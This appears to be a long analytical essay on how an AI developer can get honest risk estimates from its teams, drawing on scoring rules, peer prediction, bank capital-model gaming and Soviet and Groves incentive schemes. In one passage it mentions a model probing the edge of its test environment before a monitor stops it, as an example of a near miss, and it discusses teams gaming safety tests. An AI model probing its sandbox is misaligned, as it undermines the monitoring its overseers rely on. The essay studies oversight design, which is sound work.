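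Another option is to ask a single expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast, and pay the expert according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. Chen and colleagues show that this needs no randomisation. But it reveals only which option the expert thinks is best, so a developer that wants a figure for its register wouldn't get one. And if the expert has a stake in the decision, its share of the decision-maker's losses must be large enough to outweigh that stake. A team with 500 units couldn't cover such a share when a breach does 3,333 units of harm.

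### Forecasts that change their own outcome

An estimate can affect the risk even if no threshold exists. Engineers who read a high figure may check their work more carefully, and attackers who read it may learn where to look. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines an honest forecast, when a forecast affects the outcome, as a fixed point, which is a forecast that matches what the forecaster believes after it has had its effect. There may be several fixed points. In the paper's example, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the probability of a run after readers had seen them.

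Even when only one fixed point exists, a proper scoring rule generally doesn't make it the best report for the team. Suppose each extra percentage point in a team's report makes colleagues careful enough to lower the risk by half a point, so that a report of *r* leads to a risk of 9% − *r*/2. The only honest report is 6%, which leads to a 6% risk. Under the quadratic rule, however, the team does best by reporting 17%, which lowers the risk to 0.5%. The team's expected penalty is then 0.032 instead of 0.056, because the lower risk reduces the penalty by more than the inaccurate report adds to it.

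If a high report instead helped attackers, so that the risk was 3% + *r*/2, the honest report would again be 6%, but the best-scoring report would be 0%, which would make the true risk 3%. The same scoring rule can therefore reward exaggeration or concealment, depending on how readers react.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never honest. For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the rewards might have to range from millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability to a few cents near another. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes, as in a register that distinguishes between no breach, a minor breach and a serious one. In 948 simulated cases with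 five outcomes and randomly chosen effects, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast's probabilities and the actual ones was 0.10. Those cases are artificial, and a register that few people read would have much less influence.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) uses a model that includes audits and finds a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. A more practical remedy is to give each forecaster less influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets end up close to a fixed point if every trader has little influence. A developer could get some of this effect by combining estimates from many people, though a small team with unique knowledge would still know that readers give its view special attention.

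### Scoring a stand-in for the outcome

A developer can score forecasts of something that is related to breaches but happens more often or sooner. In Wang and Pfeiffer's 2023 design, the decision-maker has private evidence about one of the options, and experts forecast what that evidence will show. Their scores don't depend on which option the decision-maker takes, so the decision-maker can always take the one that looks best. What the experts forecast has to be verifiable and correlated with the real outcome. So far the design has only been tried in simulations, where learning algorithms performed almost as well as an ideal statistician with all the evidence.

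Near misses, such as a model probing the edge of its test environment before a monitor stops it, are a natural candidate for a register. Suppose they are five times as common as breaches, so a team with a 6% breach risk has a 30% chance of a near miss each quarter and a team with a 2% risk has a 10% chance. If the developer classes a team as risky after four or more near misses in 20 quarters, it will judge the first team correctly 89% of the time and the second 87% of the time. A rule based on whether any breach occurred would be right only 71% and 67% of the time for the two teams. Using near misses would also cut the penalty rate needed to outweigh the 100-unit stake by a factor of 25, to about 4,400, because the lie would be five times as large and the quadratic rule squares it.

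This assumes that the five-to-one ratio is known and stable. A new model might rarely probe its environment but succeed whenever it did. The team may also control the logs, and colleagues who review incidents together could agree to call a near miss a routine error. Staff outside the team should therefore define near misses in advance and count them.

Test results arrive even faster, and can come from contained trials without safeguards. But a forecast of a test score shows only what the team believes about the test, so a team can forecast honestly without disclosing that it knows the test misses the most worrying behaviour. The team can also train the model on similar tasks, or agree with the evaluators on an easy version of the test. Tests also stop being informative once every model passes them, which had nearly happened with Anthropic's most concrete tests by August 2026.

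A later review may capture more of what matters. The developer could ask the team to predict the risk an outside reviewer will assign in six months, then score the prediction against the review. The reviewer needs to be well informed and to reach a figure before seeing the team's. A reviewer who sees the team's number first may only adjust it slightly, which would make almost any estimate look accurate. Even without explicit collusion, reviewers who hope to be invited back have a reason to stay close to the team's view.

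### Scoring colleagues against one another

Peer prediction scores each person's report against a colleague's, without using outside evidence. Suppose 20% of models are risky, and an engineer who reads the logs will see a worrying sign in 80% of risky models and 10% of safe ones. An engineer who sees a worrying sign should put the chance that a colleague reading the logs independently will see one too at 57%. An engineer who sees none should put it at 14%. Each engineer answers only "worrying" or "fine", and the developer converts that answer into the matching forecast of the colleague's answer. If the colleague answers honestly, the engineer gets the best expected score by doing the same.

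The developer has to know all these percentages, and the engineers have to agree with them. A worse problem is that both engineers can answer "fine" every time. Their average penalty is then about 0.02, compared with 0.15 if both are honest. If a "fine" also protects their team's compute, they have two reasons to collude. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple version of this game repeatedly. The workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, and were less truthful than workers who received a fixed fee. Collusion was easy in the experiment and honest reporting took no effort, so the results may overstate the problem for harder tasks. But colleagues at an AI developer also deal with each other repeatedly, and unlike those workers, they can talk.

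The Bayesian truth serum, which psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know the percentages. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Answers that are more common than the group predicted earn more. The original version needs a large group with the same initial beliefs and questions with a fixed set of answers, though later versions work with two or three people. Here too, people can agree on a false answer that earns them at least as much as an honest one.

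Most experiments on the truth serum told participants that honest answers would maximise their rewards, without explaining how it worked. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it often works. In one study, people asked hypothetically how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%, while those who really had to donate gave 44%. People who got the message about honesty said 47%. But the message is true only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold, and engineers who read the original paper would find this out. Having reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms, Lehmann doesn't yet recommend using them in business or policy. The theory also assumes that respondents don't care what happens as a result of their answers, but a team with a stake in the outcome does.

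### Predicting another group's estimate

Reciprocal scoring is easier to explain. It divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021, *Reciprocal Scoring*). It can be used for questions that events will never settle, such as how risky a model would have been without safeguards. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving judgments of existential risk* for adding measures of this kind to ordinary accuracy scores when the stakes are extreme and feedback is slow.

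In the main experiment, 1,284 people made forecasts on ten short-term questions about topics such as the weather and oil prices. Karger and colleagues told some that they would be scored against what happened, and others that they would be scored against a panel of proven forecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. On the main measure, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than people who earned nothing for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible. As Lehmann notes, the participants were predicting a panel of experts rather than a group like their own. They also had no stake in a decision. The results are encouraging evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates effort, but they provide little evidence about whether it would overcome a conflict of interest.

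In theory, the method also needs at least one forecaster whom the others expect to work hard. Without one, everybody might enter the first number that comes to mind because they expect the others to do the same. Friends in different groups can swap answers. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping membership anonymous, monitoring people's reasoning and using more than two groups. Anonymity would be hard to maintain, though, inside a company where only a few dozen people understand the risk.

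Private knowledge is a more serious problem. An engineer who knows about a fault in the test environment has an incentive to leave it out of the forecast if the other group won't discover it. Karger and colleagues reply that large groups miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, but with five reviewers it is 59%.

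The most promising arrangement for a risk register is probably to have the training team predict the median estimate of an outside panel with no stake in the run. The panel gives a figure every quarter, so the team's penalty doesn't depend on whether a rare breach happens. At the penalty rate of 111,000, a team that expects the panel to say 6% would lose about 100 units by reporting just under 3%, enough to cancel its stake. If it reported 6% and the panel said 5%, it would lose only 11 units. Under the rule based on outcomes, an honest team could lose about 98,000 units if a breach occurred.

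The panel wouldn't have to examine every entry. As Lehmann points out, a proper scoring rule still favours honesty if the chance of a check is small but fixed. If one entry in four were chosen at random after the teams had reported, the developer could charge four times as much, so the same lie would lose the team 400 units if the panel examined that entry. However, the panel would need its own access to the logs, because a team that controlled what the panel saw could hide a fault, wait for the panel to settle on 2%, and report 2% itself without losing anything.

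## What banks did when their own models set their capital

Since the late 1990s, large banks have supplied risk estimates that help set their own capital requirements. Economists have studied the results closely, partly because some of the estimates are easy to check. A trading desk makes or loses money every day, so a bank that understates its trading risk should soon have more large losses than it predicted.

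### Why a low estimate saves money

A bank's capital is funding from its owners that it doesn't have to repay. Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, illustrates its purpose with the example of a bank that borrows $100 from one person and lends it to another. If the second person doesn't repay, the bank can't repay the first unless it has money of its own. Regulators therefore require more capital for riskier assets. Banks generally find capital more expensive than borrowed money, so they want the requirement to be low.

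The international rules on bank capital come from the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators. Its first rules, in 1988, sorted assets into a few groups with fixed risk weights. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100% and required capital of 8% of its value, or €8 for a €100 loan, whether the company was thriving or close to collapse. In 1996 the committee let banks use their own models for trading if a supervisor approved them. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, extended this to loans. If a bank's model gives a €100 loan a weight of 50%, the bank needs only €4 of capital for it and can use the other €4 to support a second loan of the same kind.

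### The backtest for trading risk

For trading, the estimate is the 99% value at risk (VaR), which losses should exceed on only one day in 100. The bank multiplies its one-day VaR by the square root of 10 to approximate the risk over ten days. Its capital requirement is normally at least three times the 60-day average of that figure. A bank with a steady one-day VaR of $57 million would need about $540 million in capital, and reporting a VaR 20% lower would reduce that by about $108 million.

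Regulators check these figures with a backtest, which compares past risk estimates with what then happened. Over the last 250 trading days, they count exceptions, which are days when the bank lost more than its VaR. An accurate model should have two or three. The last two columns below show how often an accurate model and one whose VaR is 20% too low would land in each zone if daily results followed a bell curve.

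| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Accurate model | VaR 20% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89% | 11% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 63% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | under 0.1% | 26% |

A bank in the yellow zone must show that its model is sound and may have to hand over detailed trading data. In the red zone, regulators treat the model as inaccurate and can make the bank use a harsher standard formula.

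In theory, the test is good at catching understatement, but the extra capital it requires is modest. A bank whose VaR is 20% too low should expect about eight exceptions a year, which would raise its multiplier to 3.75. Since 3.75 × 80% is 3, it would then need the same capital as an honest bank. The higher multiplier corrects the understatement from then on, but the bank keeps whatever it gained before that.

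Sizova argues that the penalties give banks only weak reasons to improve their models, and criticises the later Basel III reforms for halving the penalties. But Basel III also halved the basic multiplier, to 1.5, so ten exceptions still raise the requirement by a third. The reforms therefore did less damage than the halved penalties suggest, though they didn't fix the original weakness.

### Banks that ran short of capital

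The delay before a penalty is most useful to a bank that is short of capital now and hopes to raise it more cheaply later. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether such banks understate their VaR. It used 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013.

The banks' estimates were much too cautious in quiet years and much too low in the financial crisis. An accurate model would have had about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks had 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. Their average over the whole period was 0.54, which was close enough to 0.63 to make them look honest.

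Begley and colleagues then looked at each bank's equity, its capital as a share of its assets, at the start of each quarter. When equity was lower by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. That would more than triple the average rate. The comparison accounts for each bank's usual record and for events that affected all banks in the same quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues calculate that the increase corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low. In 2008 the trading requirement averaged about $1.7 billion per bank, and a fifth of that is about $340 million.

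The design's one real strength is that extra exceptions mean the estimate was too low, however much risk the bank took. A bank short of capital might gamble more, but an honestly estimated VaR would rise with the risk, so losses would still exceed it on only one day in 100.

Exceptions don't show why a model was wrong, and the banks that lost the most capital in the crisis may simply have had the worst models. To separate poor modeling from deliberate underreporting, Begley and colleagues used the jump in penalties between the green and yellow zones. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay green after one more quarter, so it has reason to be careful. A bank with four to eight can expect to be in the yellow zone anyway, where it already faces much of the extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from another exception. The quality of a bank's model,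 however, shouldn't change suddenly between three exceptions and four.

Banks below the line averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and banks above it averaged 2.38. Adjusting for equity, each bank's usual record and general market conditions reduces the difference from 2.1 to a little over one. Begley and colleagues found nothing similar when they moved the line to other places, which supports their interpretation. But only 24 observations were above the line and outside the red zone, and a bank with four recent exceptions is more likely than others to have a bad model. The test provides some evidence of gaming, but not enough on its own.

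The effect also comes mostly from the crisis. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the same shortfall in equity was associated with 4.35 extra exceptions. When Begley and colleagues left out mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and kept their full set of adjustments, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Banks may understate risk mainly when capital is scarce, as the theory would predict, but the weaker banks' models may also have broken down more badly in the crisis. The study makes the first explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out the second.

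### Convenient methods

Begley and colleagues couldn't see inside the models. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova's *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* examines three choices that 17 large banks disclosed in public reports between 2002 and 2019.

Banks can estimate losses by replaying past market movements or by generating many random scenarios, known as Monte Carlo simulation. Monte Carlo was associated with a VaR about 10% higher. Banks can estimate a ten-day figure directly or scale up a one-day figure, and scaling was associated with a VaR about 13% higher. Banks that used more than the required one year of past data reported a VaR about 50% higher, but this figure is less reliable than the others. Only one bank changed its practice on this during the study, so the comparison is between different banks, which may differ in other ways.

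Banks with low equity were about 30% less likely, on average, to choose the more cautious methods. Outside the crisis, the looser methods didn't cause enough extra exceptions to trigger penalties. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), the journal version of the study, adds that banks using the softer simulation method reported lower market risk even though their actual risk was higher.

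This is the same problem as with the hypothetical training team, which could defend 2%, 4% or 7% and entered 2%. The rules allowed each of the banks' choices, and the banks described them publicly, so a rule against false statements would not have caught any of them.

Supervisors seem to have made some difference. Mariathasan and colleagues found 252 cases in which a bank reported a model change that had needed approval. About 60% of the new models lowered the bank's capital requirement. Banks with low equity were no more likely than others to report a switch to a looser model, but they were less likely to report a switch to a stricter one. Low-equity banks probably asked for looser models more often, in which case supervisors must have rejected many of their requests. Outsiders can't check this, because the reports list only approved changes. Low-equity and high-equity banks also used more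 similar methods in countries with more supervisors per bank.

### JPMorgan's new model

In early 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. These "London Whale" trades lost at least $6.2 billion that year. In January, the office exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit.

The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the losses in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). According to passages reprinted by Common Dreams (2013), traders, risk staff and analysts in the office often attacked the accuracy of the risk measures and proposed changes that would lower the measured risk. Analysts concluded that the existing VaR model was too conservative, and the bank hurriedly adopted a new one in late January, while the office was still over its limit. When the portfolio exceeded other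 limits, managers largely ignored the breaches or raised the limits.

The new model showed a much lower VaR, and JPMorgan went back to the old one after the trades went wrong. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) recalls that the press at first blamed an innocent mistake in the new model. The blog had suspected from the start that the bank knew the change would let the office take bigger risks.

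The old model may have been too conservative, as many banks' models were in quiet years. But a bank that wanted only a more accurate model had no need to rush the change while the people who would benefit were over their limit. JPMorgan's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, didn't stop the change. The Senate report criticised the regulator for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013).

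JPMorgan is one case, and it became famous because it ended so badly. But it resembles the training team's situation more closely than any of the statistical studies do, because a unit inside a company had exceeded a limit and its own staff could influence the number compared with that limit.

### German loans, with and without a stake

The most convincing evidence comes from loans to German companies. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) covers 1,603 German banks. The 45 that chose to use their own models under Basel II were large and made about half of the loans.

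Banks switched to the new system one portfolio at a time over several years, in an order agreed with the supervisor in advance. The supervisor approved a model only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years and could show that it neither overpredicted nor underpredicted defaults. Banks couldn't switch individual loans or move a portfolio back. So for several years, the same banks were estimating the chance of default both for loans where the estimate set their capital and for loans where it didn't yet. This is close to an ideal experiment for testing how having a stake in an estimate affects it.

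Between 2008 and 2012, the banks' average estimate of the chance that a borrower would default within a year was 1.8% where the estimate counted toward their capital requirements and 2.6% where it didn't. Actual default rates were higher where the estimate counted, at 2.1% to 3.0% a year, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% where it didn't. Overall, the estimates that counted were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The gap persisted through a downturn and a recovery, so a single bad year can't explain it.

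Banks might have switched unusual loans to their own models first. Behn and colleagues therefore compared estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year, from one bank whose estimate helped set its capital requirement and another whose estimate didn't. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 45% lower, depending on the comparison.

The banks nevertheless charged about 0.9 percentage points more interest on the loans where their own risk estimates set their capital. If they had believed those low estimates, they should have charged less. This suggests that they knew about the extra risk and charged for it, but left it out of the estimates. The interest evidence is weaker than the rest because Behn and colleagues had to work out the rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

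Banks might also have charged higher interest because they had less competition for these loans. To test this, Behn and colleagues used the shape of the Basel formula, in which the risk weight rises steeply at low default probabilities and then flattens out. Lowering an estimated default probability from 1% to 0.5% cuts the risk weight by about 30 percentage points, which saves €2.40 of capital on a €100 loan. Lowering it from 3% to 2.5% saves only about 64 cents. Among the safer half of companies, the estimates used to set capital fell short of actual default rates by about 1 percentage point more than the other estimates did. Among the riskier half, there was no significant difference. A lack of competition wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

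Banks that estimated both the chance of default and how much they would lose from a default generally reported lower risk weights and had higher losses than banks that estimated only the chance of default. This counts against another possible explanation, that supervisors made banks keep using approved models after conditions had changed, because the banks with the most freedom should then have had the smallest errors. The published version, *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), also finds that banks with more to gain understated their risks more.

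### Different banks, the same borrower

Several banks often share a large loan, and each must estimate the same borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used confidential US data from 2010 to 2013 to compare the estimates of 15 banks. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default. Their estimates could be as much as 1 percentage point below those of banks with more capital, enough to improve the capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by up to a third.

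A permanent optimism that leads some banks to hold little capital can't fully explain their low risk estimates, because Plosser and Santos found the same relationship between capital and estimates when they compared each bank with its own usual behaviour. The relationship was also concentrated in loans to private companies, whose finances outsiders can't easily check. Low-capital banks' estimates were also a poorer guide to the interest rates on their loans. If these banks were only optimistic, their estimates should be too low but still distinguish good borrowers from bad ones, and their interest rates should reflect those estimates.

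### Gaming or honest error?

Banks have also overstated their risk. Pérignon, Deng and Wang argued in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (2008) that banks' reported VaR was too high, and Begley and colleagues' figures for 2002–2006 fit this. If trading results followed a bell curve, the 0.09 exceptions a quarter in those figures would imply a VaR about 28% too high. These banks were holding more capital against their trading than the rules would have required if their VaR had been accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were constantly cheating.

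A bank that overstates its VaR in quiet times may be doing so strategically, because the margin helps it stay out of the yellow zone. If its VaR is 28% too high, it can cut the figure by 20% and still pass the backtest comfortably, at least until markets become more volatile. The margin may also come from ordinary caution or crude models. In any case, a good average record is weak evidence of honesty, because overstatement in one period can cancel understatement in another.

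There is contrary evidence on loans too. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compares nine large US banks' estimates for the same loans. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically higher or lower than the rest. This comparison would not detect banks all understating their figures by the same amount, but it suggests that much of the disagreement has nothing to do with a wish to save capital. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) traces some of the disagreement between lenders to their credit models, as well as to incentives and private information. According to *Predicting Credit Deterioration* (Kärnä and Östling Svensson, 2025), default estimates also partly reflect accounting conventions.

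The studies that find gaming also disagree about which borrowers it is worst for. Behn and colleagues expected it to be worst for safe borrowers, because a small cut in the risk estimate then saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos started from the same curved formula but expected it to be worst for risky borrowers, because a bank has to cut their estimates more to save the same amount. Both teams found what they expected. They may both be right, since they studied different countries and different loans. But if a theory is compatible with either pattern, finding one of them shouldn't change anyone's view much.

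Honest error can explain why banks disagree and why most of them did badly in 2008. It is a much weaker explanation for the German comparison, where estimates of the same company's risk were lower when they counted towards capital. That result, more than the others, makes it likely that having capital at stake lowered the estimates.

It is harder to say whether anybody lied, because self-serving judgement and a convenient choice of method would also lower the estimates. The German interest rates are the best sign that somebody at the banks knew the estimates were too low, though the person who priced a loan may never have spoken to the person who built the model.

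### Would AI developers do the same?

To apply this to AI developers, one has to accept roughly five premises:

1. The people who supply the estimate gain when it is lower.
2. They have enough freedom over methods and definitions to lower it without an obvious lie.
3. Later events and penalties don't cancel the gain.
4. Teams inside a company respond to such a stake much as banks responded to capital requirements.
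5. Concern about the harm, or about the company's reputation, isn't strong enough to offset the stake.

The gain is larger at OpenAI than at Anthropic, where a bad rating has milder consequences. The bank studies suggest that estimates need the most scrutiny when a team is short of whatever the estimate controls. For an AI developer, that could mean a team that is behind schedule, or a company that has just fallen behind a rival. This is a guess by analogy with banks that were short of capital, and no study of AI developers supports it yet.

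AI developers probably have more freedom over their methods than banks ever had. Basel rules specify the 99% confidence level, at least a year of data and what counts as an exception, and banks still found ways to change their value at risk (VaR) by 10% or more. An AI developer's risk rating may rest on a verbal scale or a survey of 16 employees.

The two industries differ most in how often outcomes test their estimates. A bank's estimate is tested in public 250 times a year. Under the bell-curve assumption, a VaR that is 20% too low has an 89% chance of taking the bank out of the green zone within a year. An AI team that understates its risk by two-thirds, reporting a 6% quarterly chance of a breach as 2%, still has a 29% chance of going five years without one. If banks understated their risk despite daily checks, an AI team facing weaker checks is unlikely to be more honest. But with so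 few outcomes, nobody could repeat Begley and colleagues' study on AI breaches, so a large bias could go undetected.

Banks also have outside supervisors who must approve their models and can withdraw approval. AI developers in California and New York don't need a supervisor's approval for how they estimate risks. Evidence from Mariathasan and colleagues suggests that approval limits gaming but doesn't end it, so gaming should be worse where approval isn't required.

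Banks reported most of the figures in these studies to supervisors, which further complicates the comparison. They were misinforming a regulator, and the German interest rates suggest that they kept a more accurate view for their own use. A manager at an AI developer who asks a training team for an estimate is more like a bank's own management than its regulator, and might get a more honest answer. The statistical studies therefore bear more directly on what developers tell governments than on what teams tell their managers. The bank evidence on what teams tell their managers is mostly the JPMorgan case, plus the experiments on managers who asked head office for money.

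AI developers' motives may also differ from those of banks. Fear of a catastrophe should give their staff some reason to report risk honestly, and possibly a strong one in a small team that expects to be blamed. But bankers also lose their jobs and savings when a bank fails, and banks understated risk most during the crisis, when they were closest to failing.

On balance, the bank record is good evidence that a team's risk estimates will tend to drift down when the team chooses the method and gains something valuable from a lower estimate, even if nobody sets out to deceive. It doesn't show how large a correction an AI developer should make. The 20% for VaR and the 0.5 to 1 percentage point for German defaults come from particular rules and stakes, so adding them to a developer's own risk register would give false precision. The record also offers little evidence about safety teams that gain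 from high estimates, although the banks' overcautious VaR in quiet years suggests that people who fear a penalty for understating risk may overstate it.

An AI developer could use the German method to measure the effect on its own staff. Teams would record their estimates for several months before a threshold took effect, and the developer would then apply the threshold to one group of projects at a time, in an order fixed in advance. Where possible, two teams would estimate the same hazard, one with compute at stake and one without. With so few breaches, the developer couldn't tell whose estimates were right. But if the estimates of the team with compute at stake fell relative to the other team's in the month the threshold took effect, the threshold was probably the cause.

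## Letting teams choose a budget and a target together

A developer can offer a team a menu instead of asking it for a probability. Each item pairs something the team wants, such as a bonus or a budget, with a target it has to meet. If the developer sets the terms well, teams with different beliefs pick different items, and each team's choice shows what it expects. Soviet planners, the British energy regulator and two economists at the US Federal Reserve have designed such menus.

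### A bonus for accurate promises

Soviet enterprises earned bonuses for meeting output targets, so their managers tried to convince planners that they could produce very little. A reform that began in 1971 let each enterprise choose its own target. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) sets out the formula. The planners announce a tentative target, a tentative bonus and three rates. The enterprise can then raise its target, which increases its planned bonus at the middle rate for each unit added. Later, its bonus rises at the lowest rate for each unit it produces beyond its chosen target, or falls at the highest rate for each unit it falls short.

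Suppose an AI developer's safety team fixes weaknesses that testers have found, and expects to close 40 of these findings next quarter. The tentative target is 30 findings, the tentative bonus is 60, and the lowest, middle and highest rates are 1, 2 and 3. If the team promises 40 and closes 40, it earns 60 + 2 × 10 = 80. If it promises 30 and closes 40, it earns 60 + 1 × 10 = 70. If it promises 50 and closes 40, its planned bonus is 100, but it loses 3 × 10 for falling short and also earns 70. The team loses 2 and earns back only 1 for each finding it closes but didn't promise, and it gains 2 but loses 3 for each finding it promises but can't close.

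A team that isn't sure how many findings it can close does best to choose the target for which

chance of meeting the target = (highest rate − middle rate) / (highest rate − lowest rate)

With these rates the chance is one half, so the team promises a number it thinks it is equally likely to beat or miss. If the developer raises the highest rate to 6, the team picks a target it expects to meet 80% of the time. At a rate of 101, it picks one it expects to meet 99% of the time, the same confidence level that regulators require for a bank's value at risk. The formula is in effect a proper scoring rule for a percentile, and the developer sets the rates according to how cautious a promise it wants. Weitzman notes that a team that dislikes risk will promise less than the formula implies.

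Unlike a pure scoring rule, the scheme also rewards the work itself. A team that is about to miss its target will work harder if closing one more finding costs it less than the highest rate. Weitzman suggests basing the three rates on the value to everyone else of a unit they can plan around, the value of an unexpected unit, and the loss when a promised unit never arrives. A fix that a product launch depends on should therefore carry a high penalty for lateness.

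### When the target also brings resources

Weitzman's formula takes an enterprise's inputs as given. At an AI developer, a team that promises more will usually ask for more staff or compute, and may get them because of the promise. Loeb and Magat (1978), in *Soviet Success Indicators and Evaluation of Divisional Management*, examined the scheme for divisions of a company. The scheme no longer makes honesty the best choice when several divisions compete for the same resource.

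For example, suppose two teams want the only available engineer. Each could close 40 findings alone, but with the engineer the first could close 60 and the second 70. The developer asks each team how many findings it could close with the engineer, assigns the engineer to the team that gives the higher number, and makes that number the team's target, with the same rates as before. If both teams are honest, the second gets the engineer, and the first closes 40 findings and earns 80.

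If the first team claims 71, it gets the engineer and closes 60 findings. Its planned bonus is 142, but it loses 33 for falling short and keeps 109. That is 11 less than it would get for an honest promise of 60, but the engineer is worth 40 to it. The developer ends up with 100 closed findings instead of 110. The first team would come out ahead with any claim below 100, and the second team also has reason to exaggerate, so neither team's number would be much use in a register.

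Teams have a reason to misreport because they care how much of the resource they get. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* points out that if division managers don't care how much they receive, headquarters can just ask them what they know, and it criticises much of the earlier literature for leaving out any reason to lie.

### Charging a team for what the others lose

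Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, found a rule that deals with this. Head office collects reports from its units, divides up the resource in whatever way looks best for the whole organisation, and adjusts each unit's pay so that

unit's total = its own actual gain + the gains the other units can expect, judging by the reports − a fixed charge

The charge can be any amount that the unit's own report doesn't affect. Before the charge is subtracted, the unit's total equals the whole organisation's gain, which head office is trying to maximise. A false report could therefore only lead head office to a choice that is worse for both the unit and the organisation.

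Suppose a block of compute is worth 60 to one team and 80 to another, and only one can have it. A simple version of the rule gives the block to the team with the higher claim and charges it whatever the other team said the block was worth. If both are honest, the second team gets the block, pays 60 and is 20 better off, while the first gets nothing and pays nothing. If the first team claims 90, it wins the block but pays 80 for something worth 60 to it, so it loses 20. The second team can't gain by understating its claim. If it claimed 70, it would still win and pay 60, and if it claimed 50, it would lose the block and miss out on the gain of 20.

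A team's claim therefore determines whether it gets the block, but not how much it pays. Head office can calculate the charges from the reports alone, without knowing whether the reports are true. Groves and Loeb (1979), in *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, applied this to a company whose head office divides funds and research spending among its divisions. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that under fairly broad conditions no other scheme of this type will work, so, as with Boutilier's compensation rule, a developer that wants honesty to be best in every case has little choice about the form of the payment.

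Groves also considered a simpler arrangement in which every unit gets a share of the organisation's total gain. Honesty is then a unit's best choice if the others are honest, whereas under the Groves rule it is best whatever they do. Profit sharing also spreads the losses from one unit's bad decision over all the others, and it assumes that a unit cares only about its pay. Suppose the safeguards in the earlier example take 100 units of compute from the training team and spare the developer 200 in expected harm, for a net gain of 100. With a 1% share of that gain, the team would give up 100 units and receive 1.

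Rewarding a team more for its own results would make it work harder but report less candidly. *Resource Allocation and Firm Scope* (2006) describes this conflict in large companies. Top managers want division heads to create profitable projects, but rewarding division heads for this biases them towards their own divisions and gives them a motive to overstate what their projects need or can achieve.

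### What people do in experiments

Companies don't seem to use the Groves scheme to pay their managers, and experiments suggest why. In *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* (Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes, 2006), 198 people at a German technical university played division managers in pairs. Each learned their own division's productivity and reported a figure to a computer, which acted as headquarters and split 120 units of a resource between the two. After 12 practice rounds, they played 10 rounds for money.

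Under the Groves scheme, only 44% of the reports were true, even though honesty was always the best choice. Some participants may not have understood this, or may have wanted to help their partner. When the partners could chat anonymously before reporting, the share of true reports fell to 21.5% and the average misstatement more than tripled.

The partners had found a way to collude. In this version of the scheme, each manager's pay rose with the profit the other reported. Two managers with a productivity of 1.8 each earned 8.4 points if both reported it truthfully and 10.2 if both claimed 2.1. Either could then have earned 10.8 by reporting truthfully while the other kept exaggerating, so in theory the agreement should have collapsed, but it held even in the last round, when there were no future earnings to protect. In another version, Arnold and colleagues gave each manager a 10% chance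 of an audit in each round, and anyone caught making a false report lost that round's pay. Average misstatement fell to slightly above the level without chat, but the collusion that remained was just as stable.

Teams would collude differently in the compute example. If the first team claims that the block is worth nothing to it, the second team gets it free and saves 60, and can do the same for the first team next quarter. Two teams that share a floor and meet every week could arrange this more easily than strangers in a chat window.

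In the experiment, profit sharing produced more truthful reports than any version of the Groves scheme and left headquarters with more money. Chat even helped, because if both managers exaggerate by the same amount, the resource still goes to the right place. The managers reached a stable, efficient pair of reports 75% of the time with chat and 30% without it. But the participants cared only about their pay, which rose with the whole firm's profit, so the result is weak evidence about a team that also wants the compute for itself.

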